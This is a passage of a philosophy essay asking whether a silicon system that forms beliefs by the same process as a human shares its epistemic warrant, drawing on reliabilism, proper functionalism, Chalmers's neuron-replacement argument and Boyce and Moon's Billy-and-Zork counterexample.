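Lyons does not discuss silicon minds, but his account refers to hardware at several points. A complete description of an algorithm breaks each step into simpler steps until it reaches operations that the hardware performs directly. The school method of multiplication, for instance, relies on products of single digits. If one system looks these up in a stored table and another calculates them by repeated addition, both use the school method, but their complete algorithms differ. To form beliefs in the same way as a person, a silicon system would therefore need the same basic operations, at least for the task in question. This requirement is demanding, but it concerns what the parts do, so two different materials could meet it equally well.

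The layout of the hardware matters too. Recognizing dogs and recognizing cats have different inputs and outputs, and Lyons needs a reason not to count them as two algorithms on that basis alone. He proposes that they are one algorithm if a single mechanism handles both, so that no injury could remove the ability to recognize dogs without also removing the ability to recognize cats. If people have one such mechanism, and an engineer builds a machine with a separate module for each animal, the machine does not recognize cats by the human algorithm. But the engineer could also have built separate modules from neurons, so this difference comes from the layout and not the material.

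Physical conditions can also affect parameters. Lyons supposes, mainly to give a more detailed theory, that processes and parameters lie entirely inside the thinker. Dim light then counts only through its effect on the information available to a person. By the same reasoning, a chip's temperature would count only through its effect on processing, for example by making the steps noisier. A freak event that no law covers would not change the type.

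This supposition also helps with Wilma, who forms beliefs about dogs by seeing them, and Vivian, who forms them by hallucinating. The absence of a visible dog is outside Vivian, so it cannot by itself make her process different from Wilma's. If a scientist had stimulated her retinas exactly as a pug would have, her process would have been the same as an ordinary perceiver's. But if her hallucination comes from her own fears or memories, it involves a different and much less reliable algorithm. A silicon system whose sensors receive artificial signals would be like Vivian when the scientist stimulates her retinas, and one that generates its own "perceptions" would be more like Vivian when her fears or memories cause the hallucination.

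None of this proves that a physical classification would be a mistake. Lyons chooses psychological kinds because of his interest in epistemology, and does not claim that they are more natural than those of neuroscience or chemistry. His choice is sensible, since justification seems to depend on how someone got from evidence to belief. But a philosopher who thought that what a system is made of mattered to knowledge would have a reason to choose differently.

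### One algorithm, two levels of noise

A simple case with invented numbers shows what parameters add. Two beings tell hard objects from soft ones by touch. One has a nervous system made of neurons and the other has one made of silicon. Both use the following algorithm: take three separate readings of how far the surface gives way, let each reading count as a vote for "hard" or "soft", and believe whatever the majority indicates. Noise sometimes flips a vote. Let *e* be the probability that it flips any one vote, and suppose that the three votes go wrong independently. The resulting belief is true if at least two votes are correct, which has the probability

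(1 − *e*)³ + 3*e*(1 − *e*)²

If *e* is 0.2 in the neural system, its beliefs are true with a probability of 0.512 + 0.384, or about 90 percent. If *e* is 0.05 in the silicon system, the probability is 0.857 + 0.135, or about 99 percent.

Now suppose that a justified belief requires a process that is right at least 95 percent of the time. If the algorithm alone fixes the type, and the two beings form equally many beliefs, the type is about 94 percent reliable. Neither being's beliefs would then be justified, even though the silicon system is almost never wrong. This is Feldman's problem of overly broad types. If the noise level also helps fix the type, there are two types, and only the silicon system's beliefs meet the standard. A reliabilist who concludes that only the silicon system's beliefs are justified cannot take "in the same way" in CI to mean "by the same algorithm", because CI would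 then require both beings' beliefs to have the same status.

The difference depends on *e*, not on silicon as such. If the chip overheats and *e* rises to 0.2, the silicon system goes through the same type of process as the neural one. The neural system can also match the silicon system at its best, if it becomes calmer and *e* falls to 0.05.

Two systems can also be equally reliable without using the same process. Another silicon system could take a single reading, which is wrong 10.4 percent of the time, instead of taking a vote as the noisy neural system does. Both systems would be right 89.6 percent of the time, and the new one would be equally reliable with hard and soft objects. Someone who could observe only the objects and the resulting beliefs would find no difference between the two systems.

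### Four grains of sameness

These distinctions give four standards, or grains, for deciding whether a silicon system forms a belief in the same way as a human being.

| Grain | What has to match | Verdict on a silicon system |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | Which beliefs result from which inputs | Same way if its answers match, even if it looks them all up in a table |
| Algorithm | Also the steps, down to the operations the hardware performs directly | Same way if it takes the same steps, but not if it looks up what the person works out |
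| Algorithm with parameters (Lyons) | Also the values of variables such as noise and attention | Same way if these match too, but not if one system is much noisier |
| Physical process | Also the physical events and the material in which they happen | Different way, whatever else matches |

If two systems match at one grain, they also match at every coarser grain, provided that we compare their whole mechanisms and not just what happens on one occasion. For example, two stored multiplication tables might both contain the correct entry for 23 × 14 but differ in many other entries. Looking up that entry could be physically the same event in both systems, even though the tables as a whole compute different functions.

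The input-output function is too coarse for CI, as the elm example shows. Smith and Jones arrive at the same belief from the same leaf in the same surroundings, but only Smith knows that the tree is an elm. A strict physical standard is too fine. No two human brains are physically identical, so CI would apply to Swampman and Davidson but hardly ever to two ordinary people. We could require only the same kind of material, but we would then need to explain why that similarity matters when so many other physical similarities do not. Algorithm with parameters seems the best of the four standards, at least for anyone who thinks reliability matters to warrant, and as long as the parameter values need only be close.

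By this standard, we can't tell whether Bergmann's original Swampwoman forms her belief in the same way as a human being, because his story leaves out the steps between her sensation and her belief. The silicon functional duplicate uses the same algorithm as the human being she matches. If the causal roles of her states include how often each step goes wrong, she also has the same error rate at each step, and differs from the human being only at the physical level.

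Boyce and Moon require that a difference in species or design plan alone not make two ways of forming a belief different. All four grains meet this requirement because none of them mentions species or design plan. Beebe's original proposal could violate it. If members of one species happened to be right more often than members of another, his statistical step could count their ways of forming beliefs as different even when they reasoned identically. Kampa's restriction prevents this.

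Boyce and Moon's requirement allows for differences that usually come with a difference in species. If silicon creatures with design plan B normally use a different algorithm from humans, they normally form beliefs in a different way. But if one of them malfunctions and ends up with the human algorithm and human noise levels, no one can cite design plan B to show that it still forms beliefs differently. Someone could cite the silicon, since the requirement does not mention material, but they would have to explain why material should count.

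## Does the material itself make a difference?

A silicon functional duplicate may differ from a human being only in her material. Whether she could know less as a result depends on what the material contributes. There are four main possibilities:

- Neural tissue might be necessary for having beliefs, or for beliefs to be about anything.
- It might be necessary for conscious experience, on which perceptual beliefs seem to rest.
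- It might run algorithms that silicon cannot run, or run them with a different amount of noise.
- It might contribute nothing itself, but usually go along with a certain kind of history.

Most of the recent arguments on this subject are about consciousness. Even if one of them shows that a silicon being would feel nothing, it takes a further argument to show that the being would have no beliefs.

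### Belief and meaning

If belief requires neural tissue, a silicon system knows nothing, because it has no beliefs to which CI could apply.

Functionalists deny that belief requires any particular material. They hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role in the system it belongs to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), this was the dominant theory of mental states in the late twentieth century. A simple version might define pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing and a desire to be rid of it. Beliefs, roughly, are states that arise from perception or inference and combine with desires to produce behavior, so functionalists define them partly by how they interact with other mental states. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but someone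 who enjoys the rain may have the same belief and leave his umbrella at home.

Functionalists hold that mental states are multiply realizable, as Beebe said of process types, because different physical states can play the same role. Silicon states in a Martian or an android could therefore be beliefs if they had the right causes and effects. According to the rival identity theory, each type of mental state is a type of neural state, so a creature without neurons could not share any human belief, a consequence functionalists call "chauvinism". Some philosophers now defend the identity theory by pointing out that neuroscientists classify neural states quite coarsely, so animals with rather different brains may share them. This makes the theory less chauvinistic about animals, but probably not about silicon.

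If functionalism is true of belief, the silicon duplicate presumably believes that there is a ball in her hand. But functionalists have to decide what counts as a perceptual input. They exclude her by definition if they count only activity in sensory neurons like ours, but she qualifies if they count contact with hard, round objects.

John Searle's best-known argument targets computational functionalism, the view that having a mind is just a matter of running the right program. In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), he argues that a program consists only of rules for manipulating symbols by their form. Thoughts are about things, such as Kansas City or a cold beer, and he holds that no amount of manipulating meaningless symbols can produce a thought about anything. Since brains do produce such thoughts, he concludes that they can't do it solely by running a program.

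John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules so well that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Some defenders of artificial intelligence reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the system has no more way to work out what the symbols mean than the man does. Others put the room inside a robot, so that picking up a hamburger causes the hamburger symbol to arrive. Searle answers that the man still sees only a symbol and knows nothing about its cause. This answer is less convincing than the original story, because the claim was that the robot understands, and it could do so even if the man doesn't,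 just as a person can understand things that no single neuron does.

Searle's argument concerns programs, not silicon. He grants that an artifact could think if it were a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being, and that Martians with green slime in their heads could have mental states. He says the slime would need causal powers equal to the brain's, just as a diesel engine that drives a car at 75 miles an hour needs at least as much power as a petrol engine that does the same. But this comparison fits functionalism well, since we can measure an engine's power by what it does, whatever fuel it burns. If the brain's relevant powers are powers to take in, store and use information about objects, the silicon duplicate has them too. If they are something more, Searle needs to explain what they are and how we could tell whether the slime has them.

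He also remarks that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and sees no reason to expect more from a simulated mind. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that if a system's own physical workings have the causal structure on which consciousness depends, the system is not merely a model of consciousness, whatever we call it. The same reply works for belief only if belief also depends on causal structure. Simulating an activity clearly does amount to performing it in some cases, such as when a simulated calculator multiplies 23 by 14.

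Ned Block objects to functionalism more generally, so his argument applies directly to the silicon duplicate. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, he imagines a body with a group of little men in its head instead of a brain. Each man has one trivial job, such as pressing a button when a certain light goes on and a card on the wall shows the letter G. Together they follow a table of instructions that describes an actual person, so the body behaves as that person would. In another version, a billion people in China replace the little men for an hour, communicating by two-way radio. Block doubts that either system has a mind, and especially that it feels anything. If he is right, functionalism is too liberal, because it implies that some mindless things have minds.

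Functionalists have replied that we should not trust our intuitions about such strange systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions suggestions that people cannot attend to all the relevant functional detail at once, and that they are prejudiced against minds with slow reactions or widely scattered parts. It is also hard to see why a lump of gray tissue should be better suited to having feelings than a crowd of little men. Block admits this, but answers that we know brains can have feelings and do not know whether the crowd can.

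Another of Block's examples shows that he does not object to strange materials as such. Colonists settle in a region where tiny people in spaceships imitate our elementary particles, and within a few years the colonists' bodies consist mainly of this imitation matter. Block believes they could still think and feel pain, because their synapses work the same way electrochemically. He has more doubts about the system run by little men, because it may differ from us in both its psychological processing and its neurophysiology. The silicon duplicate differs from us only in neurophysiology, so this reason for doubt is weaker for her.

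Block has since put more weight on the neurophysiology. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, quotes a 2022 comment in which Block points out that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Pelczar takes this as a condition on having a mind at all, but Block mentions only sentience in the comment. The silicon duplicate might have beliefs without being sentient.

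Pelczar thinks that having beliefs depends only on how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. Philosophers with similar views would attribute a mind even to a system in which a computer controls a human body using an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer looks up each pattern of sensory signals, sends out the motor signals listed beside it, and opens the next sheet. Most functionalists would say that the system's inner workings are wrong for a mind. But suppose that it does believe there is a ball in its hand. It formed this belief by looking up an entry, which is not how people form theirs, so CI does not carry warrant from their belief to its own.

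### Replacing neurons one at a time

A silicon being might have beliefs but feel nothing. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that this would not happen if the being had the same functional organization as a conscious person, at a level fine enough to determine everything that person is disposed to do. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) In the brain, the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough.

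Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon being called Robot has the same organization as a man called Dave but feels nothing. We can imagine a series of cases that leads from Dave to Robot:

1. Replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did, computes a response, and gives out the same signals.
2. Replace a neighboring neuron as well. The two chips can now communicate digitally, so they no longer need devices to translate the signals between them.
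3. Continue with larger and larger groups until no neurons remain. If other cells, such as the glial cells that surround neurons, turn out to matter, replace those too.

Everyone in the series has the same functional organization. Dave is watching a basketball game and has vivid experiences of red and yellow uniforms. If Robot feels nothing, experience must disappear somewhere between them. For it to disappear suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, would have to abolish a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature works like that. So it would presumably fade. Joe, in the middle of the series, would then see a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red. He would still say the red was bright, and on a functional account of judgment he would also judge that it was. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers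 finds it far more plausible that Joe's experiences are as vivid as Dave's, and that Robot's are too.

Searle imagined a similar operation with a different result, in which the patient realizes he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice report that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could account for this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are producing the patient's amazement.

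This reply depends on Chalmers's assumption that, unless a very strong form of dualism is true, people cannot differ in their beliefs without some difference in how they function. His thought experiment keeps their functioning fixed, so everyone from Dave to Robot has the same beliefs about the game, and only their experiences are in dispute. The argument gives no independent reason to think that silicon can have beliefs, and a philosopher who thinks that belief itself requires neural tissue could reject the assumption.

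Chalmers also considers a silicon being who feels something different from what a human does. Suppose a silicon circuit would give Dave a blue experience where his neural circuit gives him a red one. We install it as a backup, with a switch. As we flip the switch, Dave's experience changes between red and blue, but he notices nothing, because his functional organization stays the same. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case. If he is right, no silicon duplicate of a human being could grip a ball and smell flowers instead of feeling the ball. Bergmann's creatures, who do this, would have to differ from us in their organization and not just in their material or design plan.

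Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, shows how someone with a biological theory of experience could reply. On the theory he considers, a particular experience is a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, just as water is liquid H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace Dave's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because it is vague how much of an organ must be neural for it to count as a brain. It is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience, so he does not have a faded one. We also cannot truly say of any one replacement that it made the experience vanish. This reply requires experience to depend on patterns across the whole brain, which is a reasonable but disputed hypothesis.

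Chalmers says that Joe is not malfunctioning, because he is functionally like the original person and so his processes work just as well. As Mogensen reports, Block replies that if Joe's experiences have faded, his capacity to notice them is misfiring badly, and that defining malfunction by functional organization alone begs the question. Proper functionalists have a reason to agree with Block, because they hold that two creatures can have the same organization although only one is working as it is supposed to. Bergmann's two readings of Swampwoman rely on the same point.

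Dung, in *Consciousness without biology*, reaches a conclusion similar to Chalmers's by a different route. He considers "psychological duplicates", which are silicon systems that behave as people do and share their organization at a fairly coarse level, such as that of algorithms. They need not match us neuron by neuron. Dung then imagines scientists with unlimited time who never make mistakes. They would start with rough signs of consciousness, such as people's reports of what they see, look for other abilities that go with these signs, and use each measure to correct the others. They would identify consciousness with whatever underlies and best explains the whole cluster. His argument has two premises:

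1. If this ideal investigation would conclude that some possible AI systems are conscious, then some possible AI systems are conscious.
2. The investigation would reach that conclusion.

Dung supports the second premise mainly by appeal to simplicity. People and their psychological duplicates would have the same abilities, and one shared kind of mechanism would explain them in both. A biological theorist could explain the abilities separately in each, but that would be more complicated. She could also accept the shared mechanism and deny that it is consciousness, but that would mean abandoning the method. Dung adds that if psychological duplicates based their tests for consciousness on their own physical makeup, human beings would fail. The duplicates' reason for denying that we are conscious would be no better than the reason Bergmann's silicon creatures have for calling Swampwoman defective.

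The second premise is open to doubt, because the best explanation of what people and their duplicates can *do* may not explain why anything feels like something to them. Dung replies that it would then be unclear how research could ever tell us which creatures are conscious. He may be right, but perhaps research cannot tell us. His argument also assumes that psychological duplicates are possible, which he admits he cannot prove.

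Schwitzgebel and Pober give another argument for minds in other materials in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. They think the universe is so large that complex, sophisticated beings have probably arisen, or will arise, many times and in many materials. It would be a suspicious coincidence, they argue, if only those made like us were conscious. This is a good reason to expect that more than one material can support consciousness, but computer chips might still be unable to.

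### A touch belief without felt touch

Bergmann stipulates that Swampwoman has the same tactile experience as a human being, so anyone who accepts the story cannot say that her belief about the billiard ball lacks warrant because she feels nothing. But some readers may not fully accept it. If they suspect that silicon cannot feel, they may hesitate to credit her with knowledge for a reason that has little to do with her design plan or the steps by which she forms her belief.

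To isolate this worry, suppose instead that the silicon functional duplicate feels nothing when she grips the ball. Some state in her still plays the role of the tactile sensation. Hard, round objects cause it, it varies with their shape and firmness, and it leads her to believe that she is holding a smallish, hard, round object. Does this belief have the same basis as a human being's?

In one sense the unfeeling duplicate forms beliefs in the same way as a human being, since the same information leads to the same belief by the same steps. But if the human being's evidence is the feeling, the duplicate lacks that evidence. Bergmann's opponents who base justification on a believer's internal mental states could argue that the original Swampwoman's belief is justified, but they could not defend the duplicate's belief in the same way, because the duplicate's mental states differ from a human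 being's. They would have to find some other evidence for the duplicate's belief or conclude that there is none.

Reliabilists don't face this problem, because the missing feeling does not make the duplicate's beliefs about balls any less likely to be true. Plantinga's four conditions don't mention feelings, although a particular design plan might require a belief to be a response to one. Bergmann's own theory is harder to apply. If a floral smell can support a belief about hardness in some creatures, it is not obvious why an unfelt signal could not support one too. But his argument is about which beliefs fit which experiences, and he could insist that a perceptual belief must fit some experience.

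Whether CI applies to the unfeeling duplicate depends on whether having the experience is part of how someone forms a belief. If it is, the duplicate does not form her belief in the human way, and CI implies nothing about her. If it is not, and CI is true, her belief has warrant whenever the corresponding human belief does. Lyons's standard of algorithm with parameters favors the second answer, because a feeling would count only if it affected the processing, and we have stipulated that the processing is the same.

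An unfeeling duplicate might know a great deal about billiard balls and still be badly mistaken about her own experience. She would presumably believe that she could feel a ball, and that belief would be false, so it could not be knowledge.

### What silicon can compute

The material might also limit how well a silicon system can copy human thinking. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth points out that the digital computers behind today's AI follow finite rules for manipulating symbols, and that such rules cannot exactly compute some functions, including ones that involve continuous quantities or randomness. Brains might implement these functions through electromagnetic fields, precise timing or freely diffusing neurotransmitters. *Only what is alive can be conscious* quotes Seth's observation that a computation stays the same whether a microsecond or a million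 years passes between two of its steps. For a living brain, by contrast, time is physical and continuous.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Milinkovic and Aru. A conventional computer has separate levels, so a programmer can ignore what the transistors are doing. They argue that everything in a brain, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, is so closely connected that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. They also think that brains compute with continuous quantities, such as flows of ions. Consciousness might require this style of computation, but other materials might also support it.

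Enactivists tie the mind even more closely to life. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes their emphasis on how living things create and maintain their own parts in constant interaction with their surroundings. Enactivists think that consciousness and cognition in living beings arise from this activity and not from information processing, but they do not necessarily rule out digital consciousness.

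Most of these claims are about consciousness. Seth defines intelligence separately, by what a system can do, and he allows that some aspects of mind might be computational even if consciousness is not. The special features of brains matter for warrant only if they affect which beliefs people form or how reliably they form them.

Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that silicon faces severe limits of this kind. Ordinary computers process information digitally and mostly one step at a time, but they are so fast, and engineers can link so many of them, that they approximate continuous and parallel processes well. Schwitzgebel admits that computers are not yet especially good at controlling a body in a complex world, but he sees no argument in principle that they could never do what a frog can.

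An example with invented numbers suggests that approximation need not do much harm to beliefs. A robot hand measures how far a surface gives way, from 0 to 10 millimeters, and stores each reading as one of 65,536 values, so rounding changes a reading by less than 0.0001 millimeters. If a human being's readings of the same surface vary by about 0.1 millimeters from one touch to the next, the rounding error is over a thousand times smaller than that variation. Rounding will affect a belief about whether the surface is hard only if the surface is almost exactly on the borderline.

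In a chaotic system, however, a small initial error can lead to a completely different course of events, so a digital copy of a chaotic brain might soon diverge from the original. But a second biological brain with a few molecules out of place would diverge too. Seth notes that computers can approximate the overall distribution of a random process, though not each instance. Approximating the distribution may be enough for CI. On Lyons's standard, a silicon system has to use the same algorithm with about the same amount of noise, but it doesn't have to make the same mistakes on the same occasions.

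A more serious problem is that there may be no human algorithm to copy. Dung discusses a 2022 paper in which Cao doubts that there is a useful level of description between behavior and biology. The roles that functionalists describe may depend on hormones and other features of the body as well as on electrical impulses in neurons. Pelczar explains how Cao's position differs from Block's. Block thinks that biology contributes something beyond function, whereas Cao thinks it matters because nothing else can perform the functions.

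If Cao's doubt is justified, we cannot compare people with silicon systems by their algorithms and parameters. We could compare only their input-output functions, which are too coarse a standard, or their physical processes, which silicon cannot share. Dung replies that nature usually has patterns at many levels, and that the success of cognitive science suggests that the mind does too. He seems to be right about some tasks, such as multiplication, where a person and a machine can surely both follow the method taught in school. It is less clear that there is a procedure both can follow for recognizing a friend's face.

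If silicon could not even do the job of a single neuron, Chalmers could still defend his principle, because it concerns only systems with the same organization. But CI would be of little use for silicon systems. They would form beliefs in their own ways, which we would have to assess directly. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats it as an empirical question whether biological materials have features that no other material can reproduce. It recommends judging analog and brain-inspired hardware separately from ordinary digital chips.

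Hardware can also differ in how it assigns work to its parts. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a system "enbrained" to the extent that specific physical parts are dedicated to specific steps of its thinking. Human brains are fairly enbrained. The visual cortex, for example, handles vision year after year, whereas an ordinary computer uses the same processor for many different jobs. Shiller suggests that enbrainment may bear on whether a system has certain mental states, possibly including beliefs. But silicon can be enbrained too. One of his examples is a Bitcoin-mining chip, in which specific circuits handle each part of a calculation.

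None of these limits would make a belief less warranted just because the limit came from silicon. A reliabilist, for example, would ask only how often the resulting beliefs were true.

### Material as a sign of history

Silicon might seem important only because silicon systems usually have a different history from creatures with neurons. Those creatures nearly always have ancestors and have dealt with the things they think about, while silicon systems usually come from a factory.

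Two creatures made of the same material can differ in what they know because their histories differ. Block imagines a newly created, cell-for-cell duplicate of someone who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate does not remember having one, because he never had one. He can therefore "fail to know what you know", even though he is functionally equivalent to the original.

History may also affect what a belief is about. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers conclude that its inhabitants' beliefs about this liquid are not beliefs about water. CI applies only to subjects who form the same belief. If Swampwoman has never had any contact with water, she may not share our beliefs about it, in which case CI cannot carry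 warrant from our beliefs to hers. It is less clear that a belief about something hard and round depends on history in this way. The standard examples involve natural kinds, such as water, or words such as "arthritis", whose meaning depends on how a community uses them.

We can use neuron replacement to separate history from material. If chips replaced a woman's neurons over several years, she would have a silicon brain and an ordinary human past, in which she learned her address and picked up billiard balls. Swampman has a brain of ordinary neurons but no past. If material is what matters, he has a better claim to knowledge than she does. But it would be strange to say that she stopped knowing where she lived when the last chip went in, while Swampman, who is a minute old, knows where Davidson lived. At least for beliefs that depend on memory, history seems to matter more than material.

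History also matters to proper functionalists who trace design plans to evolution or to a designer. Here too, a system's material is an unreliable guide to whether it has a design plan, since a factory-made silicon system has a designer, while Swampman has neither a designer nor an evolutionary history despite being physically identical to a human.

A system's history can also affect how we should interpret its behavior. Block points out that if someone designed the system of little men to mimic us, that design, rather than pain, best explains its screams and winces. Likewise, a machine's statement that there is a ball in its hand is weaker evidence that it believes this if engineers built it to talk as people do. This doubt doesn't apply to Swampwoman, because lightning created her and nobody designed her to imitate people. The machine might still have beliefs, and we could look for them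 by checking whether its internal states respond to balls and guide its hand.

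## Does forming a belief in the same way carry warrant across?

Even if a silicon system forms a belief in the same way as a human being, we need CI to infer that warrant carries over. Boyce and Moon's counterexample to CI concerns two children looking at the same red ball. It begins with what human infants seem to know about things they cannot see.

### What infants know about hidden objects

Adults take it for granted that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. Psychologists call this understanding object permanence. Following Jean Piaget, many of them used to think it did not develop until about nine months, the age by which infants reliably search for missing things. Later experimenters found ways to test infants who are too young to search.

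Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they got used to it. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In one test event, the screen hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other, the screen kept going through the space the box should have filled. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event, which suggests they thought the box was still there and expected it to stop the screen. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, got the same result with 4 1/2-month-olds, and with the 3 1/2-month-olds who got used to the screen quickly.

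A simpler explanation is that the infants may look longer at the impossible event because it is familiar, since the screen makes the same full swing they have been watching. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tested this on 52 infants aged five and a half months. The infants watched a screen turn through either 180 or 120 degrees, three or seven times, with no block behind it, and then saw the test events. Those who had watched only three times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that looking times depended on familiarity and novelty, not on whether an event was possible.

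Boyce and Moon rely mainly on other studies, citing eye-tracking experiments in which four-month-olds predicted when a moving object would reappear, and experiments in which some six-month-olds reached for objects they could not see. This evidence is somewhat mixed too. According to a summary in *Tracking of unpredictable moving stimuli by pigeons*, three-month-olds can track an object hidden for 300 milliseconds, but infants under five months do not correctly predict changes of speed behind a screen. In one study, six-month-olds did not at first anticipate where a hidden object was heading, but they quickly learned to do so if it moved in a straight line. *Development of Visual Motion Perception for Prospective Control* includes eye-movement records of a 12-month-old who looked ahead to where a car would emerge and a 4-month-old who did not.

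An infant could believe that the car still exists without being able to predict when it will come out, so failures of prediction do not show that the belief is missing. But the studies leave it unclear how early the belief appears and how much of it infants learn. Boyce and Moon need only the claim that infants sometimes know, through an unlearned belief response, that a hidden object is still there. They point out that parents make this judgment without experiments. If the claim were wrong, Boyce and Moon could probably build a similar example on another unlearned response, such as forming a belief about hardness from touch.

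They also need the response to be reliable in some environments but not in others. If objects on some planet regularly vanished when nobody was looking, the human response would produce many false beliefs there, and the opposite response would suit the local creatures better.

### Billy and Zork

Boyce and Moon distinguish two requirements for warrant. The believer has to form the belief in the right way, and the surroundings have to be suitable. Smith, in Gettier's case about the Ford, meets the first requirement but not the second. Vivian, who hallucinates a pug, fails the first. Six cases then build up to the counterexample.

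1. Billy, a human infant in a psychology experiment, sees a red ball go behind a screen. Without having learned to, he believes that it is still there. His belief seems to have warrant.
2. Because of a genetic birth defect, Billy instead believes that the ball has ceased to exist. He has not formed this belief in the right way, and it is also false.
3. Billy has the same defect, which affects only his beliefs about red objects. This time a hidden laser destroys every red object as soon as it passes behind the screen. His belief is now true, and his response is reliable in the laboratory, but he still does not seem to know that the ball is gone.
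4. Zork is an alien child whose species is very hard to tell from ours even at the molecular level. On his planet, red spherical particles often pop into existence in front of observers, and vanish as soon as any one of the observers stops observing them. Zork sees one go behind a screen and believes, through an unlearned response, that it has ceased to exist. His belief seems to have warrant.
5. Aliens abduct Billy, with the defect from the third case, and take him to Zork's planet. He sees one of the particles go behind a screen and believes that it has ceased to exist. If he did not form his belief in the right way in the third case, he has not done so here.
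6. Billy and Zork watch the same particle go behind the same screen, and both believe that it has ceased to exist. Zork knows this and Billy does not.

Boyce and Moon then stipulate that Billy's defect makes the physical process behind his belief identical to the one behind Zork's. The two children form the same belief in the same way and the same room, but only one of them has warrant. If all of this is right, CI is false.

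The argument for crediting Zork with knowledge is that any objection to his belief would apply equally to Billy's belief in the first case. Both children respond as members of their species normally do, and both responses suit the planets they come from. Counting only the human response as a source of knowledge would be unfair.

A finer standard of sameness does not seem to save CI, because the children match even in the physical events that produce their beliefs. However, Billy thinks that any hidden red object has vanished, whereas Zork may think this only of red spheres. If they would form different beliefs about a red brick, they are not using the same algorithm on Lyons's account. We can remove this difference by supposing that Billy's defect gives him exactly Zork's response to everything red.

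Some proper functionalists would reach the same verdict even if Billy had part of an alien brain. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, considers a person with an alien's organs grafted onto her brain. He holds that even if the organs had the function of reliably forming true beliefs in the alien, they do not give the person's beliefs warrant, in his graded sense of the word, unless she acquired the organs in a way that gives them that function for her.

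### The dilemma for Sosa

The last case also threatens theories of knowledge that don't involve proper function. Boyce and Moon apply it to Sosa's theory, on which knowledge is true belief that manifests a competence, meaning a disposition to get things right. Billy and Zork both have such a disposition about the red particles, and their true beliefs both seem to manifest it. So on Sosa's theory, both should know that the particle is gone.

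Sosa could deny that Billy's disposition is a competence, but he would then have to explain why Zork's is one. If he says that Zork's mind is working properly, or that Zork's response is normal for his species, Boyce and Moon will count Sosa's theory as a version of proper functionalism. If he can't appeal to either, it is hard to see what else could distinguish the two children. "Reflective" knowledge, which requires a grasp of one's own competence, doesn't distinguish them, because both are too young to have it.

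Greco has suggested a different explanation of the case in which a man's brain lesion makes him believe he has a lesion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greco thinks the trouble is that the lesion's effects are poorly integrated with the rest of the man's thinking, not that the man is unhealthy. This does not obviously help with Billy. His response to red things is an isolated exception to how he thinks about hidden objects, but Zork's may be just as isolated, since ordinary objects on Zork's planet presumably stay where they are.

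Accepting that competences depend on proper function might not be so bad for Sosa. Graham lists him among philosophers whose views resemble proper functionalism, while noting that he "tends to shy away from a substantive notion of function". But Sosa would then have to give up his Swampman objection, since Swampman has no design plan.

He could also reject the verdict that Billy doesn't know that the red particles vanish. If Billy will spend the rest of his life among such particles and always be right about them, perhaps he does know.

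### Tolly's reply

In *Swampman*, Tolly argues that the third case leaves out something important. As Boyce and Moon report his reply, he considers two ways to complete the story. In the first, the scientists will keep Billy in the laboratory for life and destroy every red ball that passes out of his sight. In the second, they will release him in a week, and he will then be wrong about every red ball he sees disappear behind something. Tolly thinks Billy's belief clearly lacks warrant in the second story, but that this is much less clear in the first. He suspects that readers who deny that Billy knows are tacitly assuming something like the second.

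He explains the difference with a condition on reliability. In slightly simplified form:

A belief has warrant only if the believer would mostly be right when forming beliefs with similar contents based on similar mental states, across all possible occasions close enough to the actual one.

The condition refers to similar contents rather than exactly the same content because some beliefs are about necessary truths. The belief that 17 is prime could not have been false, so if we considered only that belief, anyone who held it would count as perfectly reliable, even if they had guessed.

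"Close" refers to how little would have to be different for the occasion to arise, not to distance in space. Tolly imagines two people looking at real barns in a county that has no fake ones, while a county on the other side of the world is full of barn facades. One person cannot leave home. The other has a device that sends her around the world several times a day, and she is about to land among the facades without knowing it. The facades are equally far from both people, but Tolly thinks they undermine only the traveler's beliefs about barns, because only she could easily be fooled. *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* (2016) similarly argues that to find the process type whose reliability matters, we have to consider what would happen in other possible situations, not just what caused the belief.

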